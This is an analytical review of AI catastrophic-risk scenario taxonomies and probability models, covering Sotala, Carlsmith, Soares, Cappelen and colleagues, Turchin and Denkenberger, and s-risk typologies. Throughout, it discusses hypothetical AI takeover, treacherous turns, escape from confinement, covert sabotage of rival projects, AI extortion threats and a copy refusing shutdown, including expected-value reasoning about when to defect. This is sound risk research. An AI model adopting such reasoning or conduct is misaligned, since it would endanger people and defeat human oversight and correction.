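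Every branch of the tree follows the standard story, which requires a self-improving AI to become superintelligent and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala dropped both requirements in his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), published in a book that Yampolskiy edited. Sotala summarised the chapter in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*.

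An AI could do enormous damage without dominating the world, for example by destroying civilisation and itself in the same attack. Sotala therefore introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough technological or other superiority "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at ten million deaths, as in his survey with Yampolskiy.

An AI might reach this lower threshold with only a few abilities, which Sotala calls crucial capabilities. He focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. His approach answers critics who dismiss superintelligence by arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity. An AI that can design a deadly virus is dangerous even if it is worse than humans at most other things.

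How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the world's defences. A virus would do less harm if the world could quickly make and distribute a vaccine. Recent AI systems have become much better at hacking, but the danger from them also depends on how fast defenders fix software flaws. Sotala adds that anyone who already controlled nuclear weapons would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a nuclear war.

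He also questions when a treacherous turn would happen. Bostrom's version assumes the AI waits until it is strong enough to win, but a rival AI could make waiting dangerous. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of success if it acts now. In a year its chance would be 60 percent, but there is a 75 percent chance the rival will have taken over by then. Waiting would succeed only 0.25 × 0.6 = 15 percent of the time, so the AI does better to act now even though it will probably fail.

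A failed takeover might still kill hundreds of millions of people. It could also weaken the institutions that would have dealt with the next dangerous AI, and so lead to a later catastrophe that humanity does not survive. Some AIs might turn on their makers only to gain enough independence to resist stronger AIs, without wanting to take over.

### Letting the AI out

Sotala lists reasons why developers might release an AI, whereas in the standard story they want to keep it under control and it escapes. A company might want to keep up with its competitors, and criminals or terrorists might have their own uses for the AI. Some people might believe it deserves freedom. Others might trust its values or think it too weak to do harm, and someone close to death might see it as a last hope.

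An AI could also have practical control while officially confined. In Sotala's example, an AI only advises a company, but it has never been wrong, so no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

Most of these cases would fall under a single entry in Barrett and Baum's tree, the one for a superintelligence created without containment. Sotala's longer list is more useful for prevention. A regulation that binds every company could reduce the pressure to release an AI early, but it would do little about a manager who trusts an AI adviser with a perfect record.

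### Counting the combinations

Sotala summarised the chapter in a table with five dimensions. A scenario consists of one option from each. The version below counts the most specific options. It reduces the second dimension to low or high, as Sotala does in his examples, although he describes it as a range.

| Dimension | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | Decisive; major | 2 |
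| How capable the AI is when it stops cooperating | Low; high | 2 |
| Source of its power | Abundant spare hardware; ever-faster hardware; ever-smarter software; a collective takeoff; biological warfare; cyberwarfare; social manipulation; another crucial capability; a gradual shift in power | 9 |
| How it becomes autonomous | Escape by manipulating people; escape through a technical weakness; release for economic or competitive reasons; for crime or terrorism; for ethical or philosophical reasons; in desperation; because it seems too weak to do harm; because people trust its values; officially confined but in control | 9 |
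| Number of AIs | One; several | 2 |

These options give 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations, not all of which are coherent. A collective takeoff by a single AI makes little sense, and an AI to which people have gradually handed over the economy hardly needs to escape. Some scenarios also combine several options, since an AI could use spare hardware to design faster hardware, then use that to write better software.

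The total also depends on how finely Sotala divided his categories. He distinguishes trust in an AI's values from trust in its weakness. Merging these two options would reduce the count to 576 without making any disaster less likely. The count therefore measures how many scenarios someone might examine, not the size of the risk.

Sotala describes four of the combinations, including the standard takeover. In "The wars of the desperate AIs", many groups build AIs that do not share human values and are not yet very powerful. Each AI suspects a stronger one may exist elsewhere, so it attacks despite a low chance of success. People contain the attacks, but only after catastrophic damage.

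In the scenario "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google follows an AI's strategic advice and becomes so powerful that society cannot stop it. The AI writes code that people find hard to understand, and this code secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world. The AI never escapes or openly attacks. The outcome is partly an accident and partly the result of a company's pursuit of power, so it is hard to place in either category.

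### Do more routes make disaster likelier?

Sotala argued that blocking one route to catastrophe is not enough, because the others stay open. That is correct if each route is sufficient on its own, and adding a route never lowers the total risk. But the probabilities matter more than the number of routes. Ten independent routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, give a total risk of about 1 percent, which is less than that of a single route with a 5 percent chance.

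The routes may also share a condition. Most of Sotala's scenarios require an AI that is willing to act against human interests. If the chance of such an AI is *q*, and each route then has a probability *pᵢ*, the total is

*q* × [1 − (1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)]

which can never be greater than *q*. With *q* at 10 percent and twenty routes of 30 percent each, the total is just under 10 percent, and a twenty-first route would add almost nothing. Somebody who thinks *q* is tiny can accept every route on the list and still consider the danger small.

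The same limit applies to a later argument, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. It describes several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, that could each let an AGI with strong scientific skills quickly outperform people. These advantages make it more plausible that an AGI would become powerful, but a powerful AGI is dangerous only if it also has harmful goals or serves people who do.

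### Does disaster or survival need more to happen?

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on AI that seeks power. In his model, an existential catastrophe by 2070 requires that (1) it becomes possible to build AI that can plan and understand its strategic position, (2) people have strong incentives to build and use it, (3) it is much harder to build versions that do not seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still seem attractive to use, (4) some AIs in use seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, (5) these AIs permanently disempower humanity, and (6) this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

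Carlsmith multiplied his estimates for the steps and got roughly 5 percent. A year later he raised this to more than 10 percent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. Small changes in the estimates can double the result. Six equally likely steps give 5 percent if each has a probability of about 61 percent, and 10 percent if each is about 68 percent.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that figure much too low. The following year he published his own model, under his forum name So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. World conditions have to allow somebody to use AGI to make things safe. Researchers have to solve alignment, the technical problem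 of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The organisation that first builds AGI has to recognise a real solution under great pressure. Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent, not counting misuse.

EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples. A conjunctive model has an AND gate below the disaster, and a disjunctive model has an OR gate. The choice between them can determine the estimated probability of disaster. If disaster requires six independent events, each with a probability of 60 percent, its probability is 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent. If survival requires six such events, the probability of disaster is about 95 percent.

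Their disagreement is therefore largely about which events are necessary. Soares concedes that some of his are not, since a good enough technical solution might make up for bad management or poor international cooperation. A commenter on his post, titotal, pointed out that Soares also assumes an early hostile AGI would defeat humanity. If people could defeat it, a failure of alignment would not be enough to cause ruin.

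Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor enough for an early AGI to win. He gave the example of the board game Go, where only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. This shows how quickly AI can overtake people at a task, but it is weaker evidence about a conflict, because Go has fixed rules and the losing side cannot switch off the computer.

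Soares also accepts that his requirements are correlated. A society competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, so multiplying their separate probabilities would make survival look too unlikely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that humanity is competent, in which case it solves each of three problems with a probability of 90 percent. Otherwise it solves each with a probability of 10 percent. Each problem then has a 26 percent chance of a solution, and simple multiplication gives 0.26³, or about 2 percent, for all three. The correct figure is

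0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.147

or about 15 percent. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which humanity is competent. A longer list would lower the figure, but far more slowly than simple multiplication implies. With ten problems, the chance of solving them all would be about 7 percent, while simple multiplication would give about 1 in 700,000. Soares remained pessimistic because he thought humanity had shown little competence, and he cited the American government's response to COVID-19. That is a judgement about institutions, and the structure of his model does not support it either way.

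*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a different objection to Carlsmith's model. The model's steps concern whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but humanity needs to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that has survived until 2070 could still be in great danger.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask critics of AI risk to explain how humanity would survive, and describe four ways it could. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. With alignment, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying us. With oversight, people reliably detect and disable AIs that would destroy us.

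Any one of these is enough, so humanity fails to survive only if all four fail. The probability of this is

*f₁* × *f₂* × *f₃* × *f₄*

where each *f* is the chance that one safeguard fails if those before it have already failed. This avoids the assumption of independence, but the estimates are harder to make. Someone has to judge how well oversight would work in a world where AI was extremely powerful, nobody had banned it and alignment had failed.

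If each of the four safeguards has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each one 10 percent gets about 66 percent, and an optimist who gives each one 90 percent gets 1 in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires great confidence in the safeguards. That follows from the arithmetic, but reasonable disagreement about each safeguard also produces enormous disagreement about the total.

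Soares thinks survival requires many successes together, while Cappelen and colleagues think one success is enough. Barrett and Baum labelled the same uncertainty "AND/OR?", but applied it to four precautions in a seed AI rather than to the whole future. Both views could be partly right, because alignment alone might save humanity but may require a correct theory, a correct implementation and a developer who uses both.

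A safeguard also has to keep working. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If oversight had an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure in a thousand years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. They acknowledge that better AI may improve safety methods, but expect periods in which the dangers grow faster than the protections.

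In a commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that their method can overstate the risk, because there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, so it gives an upper bound. A list of routes to disaster can also omit some, so it gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10 percent covers a much shorter period, yet it is higher than the 6.25 percent that comes from giving each safeguard an even chance. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Cappelen and colleagues do not count a future in which AIs hold political power but leave people free in their personal lives. Without a difference in definitions, a person could not consistently hold both estimates.

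Dung's main example of a neglected way to survive is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Sotala's desperate AIs also have powerful rivals, but in that scenario the rivalry causes the catastrophe. The more likely outcome depends on whether an AI expects to gain more from attacking early or from leaving the others alone. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's scenario as a fifth way to survive, but note that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining. They also accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it overstates the risk by much.

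### Remedies that conflict

Mapping routes together can also show when a remedy for one danger makes another worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of access to powerful AI. Restricting access to governments and trusted groups might prevent some disasters, but it could concentrate power. Sharing AI widely and making research more transparent would help against that danger but might worsen others.

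Cappelen and colleagues describe a more uncomfortable conflict. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI defeats the safety system and destroys humanity. A disaster in 2030 might have led to a ban. They want people to prepare to use any accident that occurs as an opportunity for a ban, but they do not propose causing accidents or conclude that every accident should be allowed to happen.

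A fault tree with fixed probabilities would miss this effect, because it would show the safety system reducing one risk but leave the chance of a ban unchanged. To include the effect, a modeller would have to estimate how governments respond to disasters and to near misses.

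## How do the dangers change as AI develops?

The example of the small city depends on timing, since the weaker AI comes ten years before the stronger one. Turchin and Denkenberger based a classification on that kind of sequence and published it in *AI & Society* in May 2018. They argued that each level of AI power has its own typical catastrophes, so a precaution that works at one level may be useless at the next.

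They counted only catastrophes that would kill everyone or end civilisation, a far higher threshold than the ten million deaths Sotala used, but still arrived at several dozen scenarios.

### Power and agency

The classification is a grid with eight rows and ten columns. The rows are ordered by the AI's power, from the narrow AI of 2018 to an AI that has spread across the galaxy. Turchin and Denkenberger expected power to grow with time, so each row also roughly indicates how long people have to prepare.

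The columns show whose agency is involved, and therefore who would have to act differently to prevent the catastrophe. Three cover people, who may cause it through error or terror (Torres's distinction), or by accepting a small risk to everyone for private gain. One covers bugs in an AI. Three cover an AI's goals, which may be unrelated to human values, based on a misinterpretation of them, or faithful to the aims of malicious people. Another covers interactions among many agents, as in an arms race. The last two involve no agent. One covers AI that is only a tool or only answers questions, and the other covers disasters that happen because no AI was there to prevent them.

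The table gives one of their examples for each row.

| Stage | The AI's situation | Example | Whose agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Present systems | An accident in critical infrastructure | Human error |
| Narrow AI | "Robotic brains" in cars, drones and home robots | Swarms of killer drones | Human terror |
| Young AI | Human level | Robots replace people | Many agents |
| Young AI | Has turned on its makers | The AI kills people to dominate the world | An AI without human values |
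| Young AI | Still confined | The AI causes a disaster so that someone releases it | An AI without human values |
| Young AI | Escaped and hiding | The AI uses people's atoms as material | An AI without human values |
| Mature AI | In control of the Earth | The AI stops working | The AI's own bugs |
| Mature AI | Spread across the galaxy | An alien AI attacks | Many agents |

The column for many agents described an early version of what was later called structural risk. Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that regulating any one participant would not stop an arms race, though measures affecting the whole of society might. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made much the same point nine months later.

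However, a column does not always point to one group of people. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Turchin and Denkenberger give the crash as an example of human error because the safety driver was not watching the road. They then argue that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on it, and for this crash they recommend better software for recognising pedestrians. The driver's mistake and the programmers' both count as human error, but they need quite different remedies.

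### Narrow AI

Narrow AI cannot improve itself, but it may be superhuman at something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. Turchin and Denkenberger worried most about computer viruses with some AI in them. Such a virus could read someone's email and write a convincing message in the same style, perhaps offering a colleague the new version of an article. It could also adapt itself to many kinds of machine.

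The damage from a computer virus would depend on which machines it reached. A few systems that control nuclear weapons might be enough for a global catastrophe, whereas an attack through robots might need billions of them. They thought a virus confined to one kind of target would not cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost everything. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies would have time to prepare.

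They were similarly cautious about drones. A swarm that recognises and kills people is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by itself. But it could make war between states more likely, because an attacker can use drones anonymously and there are fewer barriers to escalation than with nuclear weapons. In biology, they feared that narrow AI might help an attacker design several dangerous viruses and release them together.

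Other dangers at this stage don't require an attacker. Turchin and Denkenberger compare people to a species that declines because competitors take over its habitat, not because predators eat it. If human labour lost its value, an automated economy might continue without needing people, and in about a century humans could be something like an endangered species. Since 2024, writers have developed this idea of a gradual loss of human influence much further. The grid also includes unemployment caused by AI, although the paper's introduction excludes that subject.

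Delay is also dangerous. The longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more robots and connected devices a virus could infect. Thousands of people might also learn to make dangerous pathogens, and Turchin and Denkenberger doubted that humanity could control them without a powerful AI. Few other early classifications count the absence of AI as a risk. But the danger of delay is a reason to build superintelligence only if it would remove more risk than it adds, and the grid contains no probabilities for comparing the two.

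### Young AI

Their main addition to the standard account was the stage of young AI. A young AI is slightly more capable than people and has begun to improve itself, but it is not yet superintelligent. It must act quickly, because its owners may switch it off and a rival AI may overtake it. Whatever its final goal, it first has to survive, gather resources and defeat its rivals, so an AI with the goal of making paperclips would at first behave in almost the same way as one with the goal of making humans happy.

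In the companion chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger list the opponents such an AI would face: its owners, nation states, other research teams and other AIs. They conclude that even a benevolent AI would have reason to arm itself.

They limit this argument to AIs that want to secure their own long-term existence or whose goals extend across the whole Earth. If designers had managed to make an AI accept correction, it would not fight its owners. Where the argument does apply, it gives a further reason to distrust good behaviour in testing. A young AI might reveal little about its final goals simply because it has not started to pursue them, whereas an AI planning a treacherous turn has to pretend.

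A young AI might also be more violent than a superintelligent one, because it lacks the time and ability to find an elegant plan. It might provoke a nuclear war or release a simple biological weapon, whereas an AI with advanced nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger expected the danger to peak between the creation of the first self-improving AI and the point when one AI, or a group of them, gains power over the world.

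A confined AI might start a war so that its operators would release it to help them fight. After escaping, it might kill people to stop them from building rival AIs, or because it understood human psychology poorly and found a world without people easier to predict.

An AI that only gives advice could also be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger take an example from the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, in which people ask a machine to stop population growth. Without intending to hurt anyone, it recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate a dangerous pair of genes.

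Even a benevolent AI might threaten to destroy humanity if it expected enough good to come from winning. Let *V* be the value of victory to the AI and *L* the loss it assigns to human extinction. Suppose the threat works 1 percent of the time and the AI carries it out the other 99 percent. The plan's expected value is

0.01 × *V* − 0.99 × *L*

which is positive whenever *V* is more than 99 times *L*. An AI that hopes to fill many galaxies with happy people might easily value victory that much. The danger comes from letting *V* grow without limit, so designers could reduce it by capping how much any one outcome can count.

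AI may not develop in the order the grid shows. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI that cooperates with its owners does not need to spend effort hiding, so it should grow faster than one that rebels early. It could then turn on its owners once it was fully superintelligent. In that case there would never be a confined rebel or an AI in hiding, and the two of the eight rows that cover those stages would describe the less likely route.

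### A gap of seven days

Whether a young AI has rivals depends partly on how close together the AI projects finish. Turchin and Denkenberger estimated that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI. They assumed that all of these were within two years of each other and that their finishing dates were evenly spread. The gap between one success and the next is then

730 days ÷ 100 = 7.3 days

They call this the median gap, but it is the average. A few long gaps pull the average above the median, which is about 5 days if the dates fall at random within the two years. In the companion chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar estimate for 1,000 teams over one year and get a gap of around eight hours, where the average is 8.8 hours.

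The first AI might not gain a decisive strategic advantage within a week, because it would have to test each new version of itself. In that case, several AIs would take off together, with chaotic results.

The figure of 100 teams was reasonable. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* from GCRI, the think tank where Barrett and Baum worked, found 72 projects and raised the institute's count for 2017 from 45 to 70. With 70 teams, the average gap would be 10.4 days, which changes little. But the largest project had over 100 times as many people as the smallest, so it seems unlikely that all of them were within two years of each other. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves counted about ten main players. If only those ten can finish within the two years, the average gap is 73 days.

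The assumption of an even spread is also doubtful. The most important gap is between the first team and the second, and the front of a race is usually less crowded than the middle. If the finishing dates of 100 teams followed a bell curve, with about 95 of them inside the two years, the gap between the first two would average about 65 days, roughly nine times the original estimate.

Rivalry could shorten the gap between teams again, because a team that hears of a competitor's success may launch its own AI prematurely. Turchin and Denkenberger mention the telephone, for which two inventors filed patent papers within hours of each other, and the race to bring samples back from the Moon. People remember these races partly because they were close, so they are poor evidence of how close a typical race is.

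Recent leads in AI have lasted much longer than a week. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* adds that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company's lead may last longer than its model's, since the next leading model can come from the same company. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

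Turchin and Denkenberger allow even a hard takeoff to last weeks or months, so an AI with a seven-week lead could still have rivals. Bostrom expected the first AI's lead to grow as further improvement became easier, but Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may slow as it goes on, which would let the second AI catch up.

### Mature AI

A mature AI controls the Earth and can pursue its final goals, so differences between goals that hardly mattered earlier now determine what happens to people. An AI with no interest in people might leave for space but prevent anyone from building another AI. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth in the dark. Turchin and Denkenberger thought an AI was less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had believed, because it could have many reasons to keep people alive.

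An AI with a benevolent goal could fail in stranger ways. It might come to believe in an afterlife and kill people to send them to paradise. It might count animals or extraterrestrials as human and decide that living people threatened them. If it learned human values from the most popular television series, it might build a world like *Game of Thrones*. Several of these cases resemble Bostrom's perverse instantiation.

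Two benevolent AIs might also go to war. If one cared only about humans and the other about all living things, the first could seem purely evil to the second. They could show each other their source code to prove their intentions, but an AI could fake its code. A war between a friendly AI and an indifferent one might be worse for people, because the indifferent AI could exploit its enemy's concern for them by threatening to kill them unless the enemy gave in.

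The grid's example of such a conflict is a cold war between two AIs, listed in the row for a singleton. That can't be right, since a singleton by definition has no equal. The paper's text discusses these wars under a soft takeoff, before any AI has won, yet none of the rows for young AI includes one.

### When an AI stops working

The most unusual danger Turchin and Denkenberger describe is that a mature AI halts. By then people might depend on it for food, power, brain implants and protection from other AIs, all of which could fail together. Its military drones might keep operating without supervision and start a war.

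Some of the causes are technical. The first programmers may have left a mistake that becomes apparent only much later, and the AI may add new bugs each time it rewrites its code. A copy made for testing might refuse to let the original switch it off. Parts of an AI spread across a galaxy might rebel because commands from the centre would take so long to reach them. In a small precedent from the early 1980s, a rule that kept copying itself brought the self-improving program Eurisko to a halt.

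Other causes are philosophical. An AI might realise that facts alone cannot justify its goal, a possibility that appears on Turchin's 2015 map. It might decide that an infinite universe already contains infinite good, so nothing it does makes any difference. It might also begin to doubt that it exists.

It isn't clear why such thoughts would make an AI stop. An AI that can't justify its goal has no better justification for doing nothing. The companion chapter also lists protecting existing goals among the drives that an advanced AI would tend to develop, which gives it a reason to resist such a change of mind. Turchin and Denkenberger thought the problem most likely in an AI designed to revise its own goals, and the objection is weaker for that kind of AI.

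They also rely on the mathematician Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They infer that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt. That doesn't follow, because people can often settle the question for a particular program, such as one that counts to ten and then ends. An advanced AI may well be too complicated to analyse, but Turing's proof does not show that it must be. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves considered late halting improbable.

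### Does each stage need its own remedy?

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that no single solution can cover all these risks. Giving an AI human values does not help against a virus that has no goals of its own and does what a criminal designed it to do, and antivirus software would not stop a superintelligence. Neither measure would prevent a war between two benevolent AIs. A ban on AI would leave people to face other dangers without its help.

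This is convincing for measures that act on one system at a time, but less so for measures that interrupt the sequence. Most of the scenarios in the last five rows require an AI that has improved itself, so a permanent worldwide ban on self-improvement would prevent most of them. The number of scenarios is therefore a poor guide to the number of remedies needed.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global ones, which ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. It sorts the global solutions into four groups: preventing advanced AI altogether, letting the first superintelligence stop all others, having many AIs police one another, and making humans part of the AI itself. A ban on advanced AI would be very hard to enforce.

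They thought an effective ban would need something like a world government with the power to use force. Only a spectacular accident might create support for it, such as a virus that hacked hundreds of planes and crashed them into nuclear power plants. A disaster at the narrow stage could then prevent a worse one later, a possibility Cappelen and colleagues also raised. Using the first superintelligence to stop the others has a different drawback, because it gives everybody a motive to turn AI into a weapon.

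Turchin and colleagues therefore recommend considering how a local solution could spread worldwide when choosing one. A method for aligning one AI achieves little globally if other teams are free to ignore it. This advice is more useful than the 2018 conclusion, which only warned that one remedy is not enough, because it gives a reason for combining particular remedies.

### Orphaned risks and empty cells

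The grid gives an attack by an alien AI the same space as an accident in critical infrastructure. Turchin and Denkenberger included so much partly to cover "orphaned" risks, which someone had described but researchers no longer discussed, perhaps because they were unfashionable or because rival groups had fallen out. They also argued that researchers must list all the plausible hypotheses before they can weigh them properly.

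That justifies a long list as a first step. The next step is to weigh the entries, though the paper leaves estimates of relative probability to future work. It offers a few verbal judgements, such as that late halting is improbable, but too few to guide a government deciding what to prepare for first.

Turchin and Denkenberger's inclusiveness did prove useful for software flaws. They complained that both main camps, those worried about jobs and those worried about a rapid takeover, neglected AI viruses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws by itself. Anthropic's partners were using the model to repair software, so this was not the attack that Turchin and Denkenberger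 feared, but it did involve an ability they had described.

Only 26 of the grid's 80 cells contain an example. An empty cell might mean that a combination is impossible, unlikely or something nobody has thought about, and there is no way to tell which. Some of the gaps are hard to defend. The columns for human error, terror and risk-taking are empty after the second row, although people would still make mistakes once AI reached their level. A company that put profit before safety and released a self-improving AI too early would belong there. The column for bugs also has no entry for young AI, although an AI that rewrites itself in a hurry seems especially likely to introduce bugs.

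The rows also follow one main path, the standard story as Bostrom and Yudkowsky told it. Turchin and Denkenberger treated this as a baseline and discussed some alternatives. In one, an AI built from existing kinds of neural network never improves itself much but becomes the basis of a repressive state.

Progress since then has not clearly followed the baseline. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, in a roughly straight line. A sudden takeoff could still come later, but today's systems are already hard to place in a single row. The ability to find software flaws, which the paper lists under narrow AI, appeared in a general-purpose model. Yet as of July 2026, Epoch AI had seen little evidence that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly. If abilities continue to develop this unevenly,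 people may have to deal with dangers from several rows at once.

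## How were outcomes worse than extinction classified?

In their catalogue of AI catastrophes, Turchin and Denkenberger deliberately left out futures in which people or other beings survive but suffer terribly. Other writers studied those futures and use the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Work on outcomes worse than extinction grew out of an argument about colonising space. Tomasik argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that colonisation would probably increase total suffering, because settlers might take wild animals to other planets or run simulations of creatures that feel pain. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor called for more work on such risks. Daniel introduced the idea to a conference audience in *S-risks* (2017), and Sotala and Gloor examined AI's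 role in these risks in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017).

Baumann's introduction to the subject, on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering, also dates from 2017. The three types that later writers use come from *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018). Baumann updated that text in 2022, and it now mentions a "previous chapter", so some of its wording probably comes from *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann's book of the same year.

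These writers were even more closely connected than the early writers on pathways. Sotala, Gloor and Daniel all represented the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Sotala and Gloor thanked Althaus, Baumann and Daniel for comments.

### How much suffering counts?

Sotala and Gloor reserve the term "s-risk" for severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Baumann requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than current suffering. By that standard, factory farming is not an s-risk, although it is a leading example of how one could arise. Althaus and Gloor compare the suffering with the amount that people should expect in the future and could influence, so their threshold rises as that amount increases.

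These thresholds are easier to reach than they sound, because the futures involved could contain so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in hellish conditions, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, more than a million times the number of people alive today. Althaus and Gloor count an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings as an s-risk even in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, though the same ratio applied to today's population would give fewer than one unhappy person.

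An s-risk is therefore not always worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor separate three outcomes:

- **Astronomical suffering:** a fraction of the population suffers so badly, and the population is so large, that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- **Net suffering:** at some point, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- **Pan-generational net suffering:** unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

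If one happy life makes up for one unhappy life, only pan-generational net suffering is sure to be worse than a universe in which nobody ever lived, because a period of net suffering might be followed by a much longer and happier one.

### Incidental, agential and natural

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of achieving some goal causes suffering that nobody wanted for its own sake. Bostrom's mind crime would be an example if an AI ran vast numbers of conscious simulations for research.

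An agential s-risk arises when an agent deliberately causes the suffering, out of cruelty, hatred or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat. A future government might keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them. (Torres's "agential risk" is broader in one respect, since it includes accidents.)

A natural s-risk arises without any agent causing it. Wild animals on Earth endure hunger, disease and predators, and the same might be true on many other planets. Baumann worries least about this type because nobody has found alien life and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. DiGiovanni keeps all three types in a later introduction, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

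Baumann's distinction between incidental and agential suffering is separate from the one between "by mistake" and "on purpose" in Yampolskiy's matrix. Yampolskiy asked whether people meant to make the AI dangerous, while Baumann asked whether anyone, human or machine, meant to cause the suffering. Either kind of suffering could come from an AI made dangerous by mistake or on purpose.

| | Incidental suffering | Agential suffering |
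|---|---|---|
| **People made the AI dangerous on purpose** | A terrorist's AI sets out to kill everyone and uses robot workers that feel pain | A sadist's AI tortures people |
| **People made the AI dangerous by mistake** | An AI with the goal of making paperclips runs conscious simulations for research | The same AI tortures simulated minds to extort something from a rival |

Incidental suffering does not require a mistake. A company might use a reliable AI to run something like a factory farm for digital minds and get the product it wanted, without caring about the minds.

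The natural type doesn't fit anywhere in the matrix, because animals on a distant planet would suffer whether or not anyone had built an AI. Even its "environment" column covers only surroundings that make an AI dangerous. The closest match in the early schemes is Turchin and Denkenberger's column for disasters that happen because no AI was there to prevent them.

### Where the types overlap

Baumann calls the suffering of animals on another planet natural if they evolved there, and incidental if people brought them while making the planet habitable, even though the animals' lives might be identical. This case is easy to classify if one knows the planet's history.

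Threats are harder to classify. Baumann treats them as agential because an agent who carries one out causes suffering deliberately, but the suffering is also a means to something else, as in the incidental type. Daniel avoids the problem by listing conflict separately from evil intent and accident. His example, from the television series *Black Mirror*, is a technician who makes a digital copy of a woman experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. The technician doesn't want to hurt her, only to make her obey.

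A firm policy of never giving in to threats might discourage someone like the technician, but it would not discourage a sadist.

Cruel games are also hard to classify. Baumann puts entertainment with conscious characters under incidental suffering, whereas Sotala and Gloor discuss it alongside sadism and punishment. Using characters that feel nothing could prevent the harm if a player only wants an exciting battle, but it would not satisfy a player who wants the victims to suffer.

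### AI as cause and cure

Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence could cause an s-risk. One is "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger system that can suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. If it is also the most efficient way to guide a machine, a superintelligence might build enormous numbers of workers that feel pain, and might have no reason to develop the empathy that evolution gave people.

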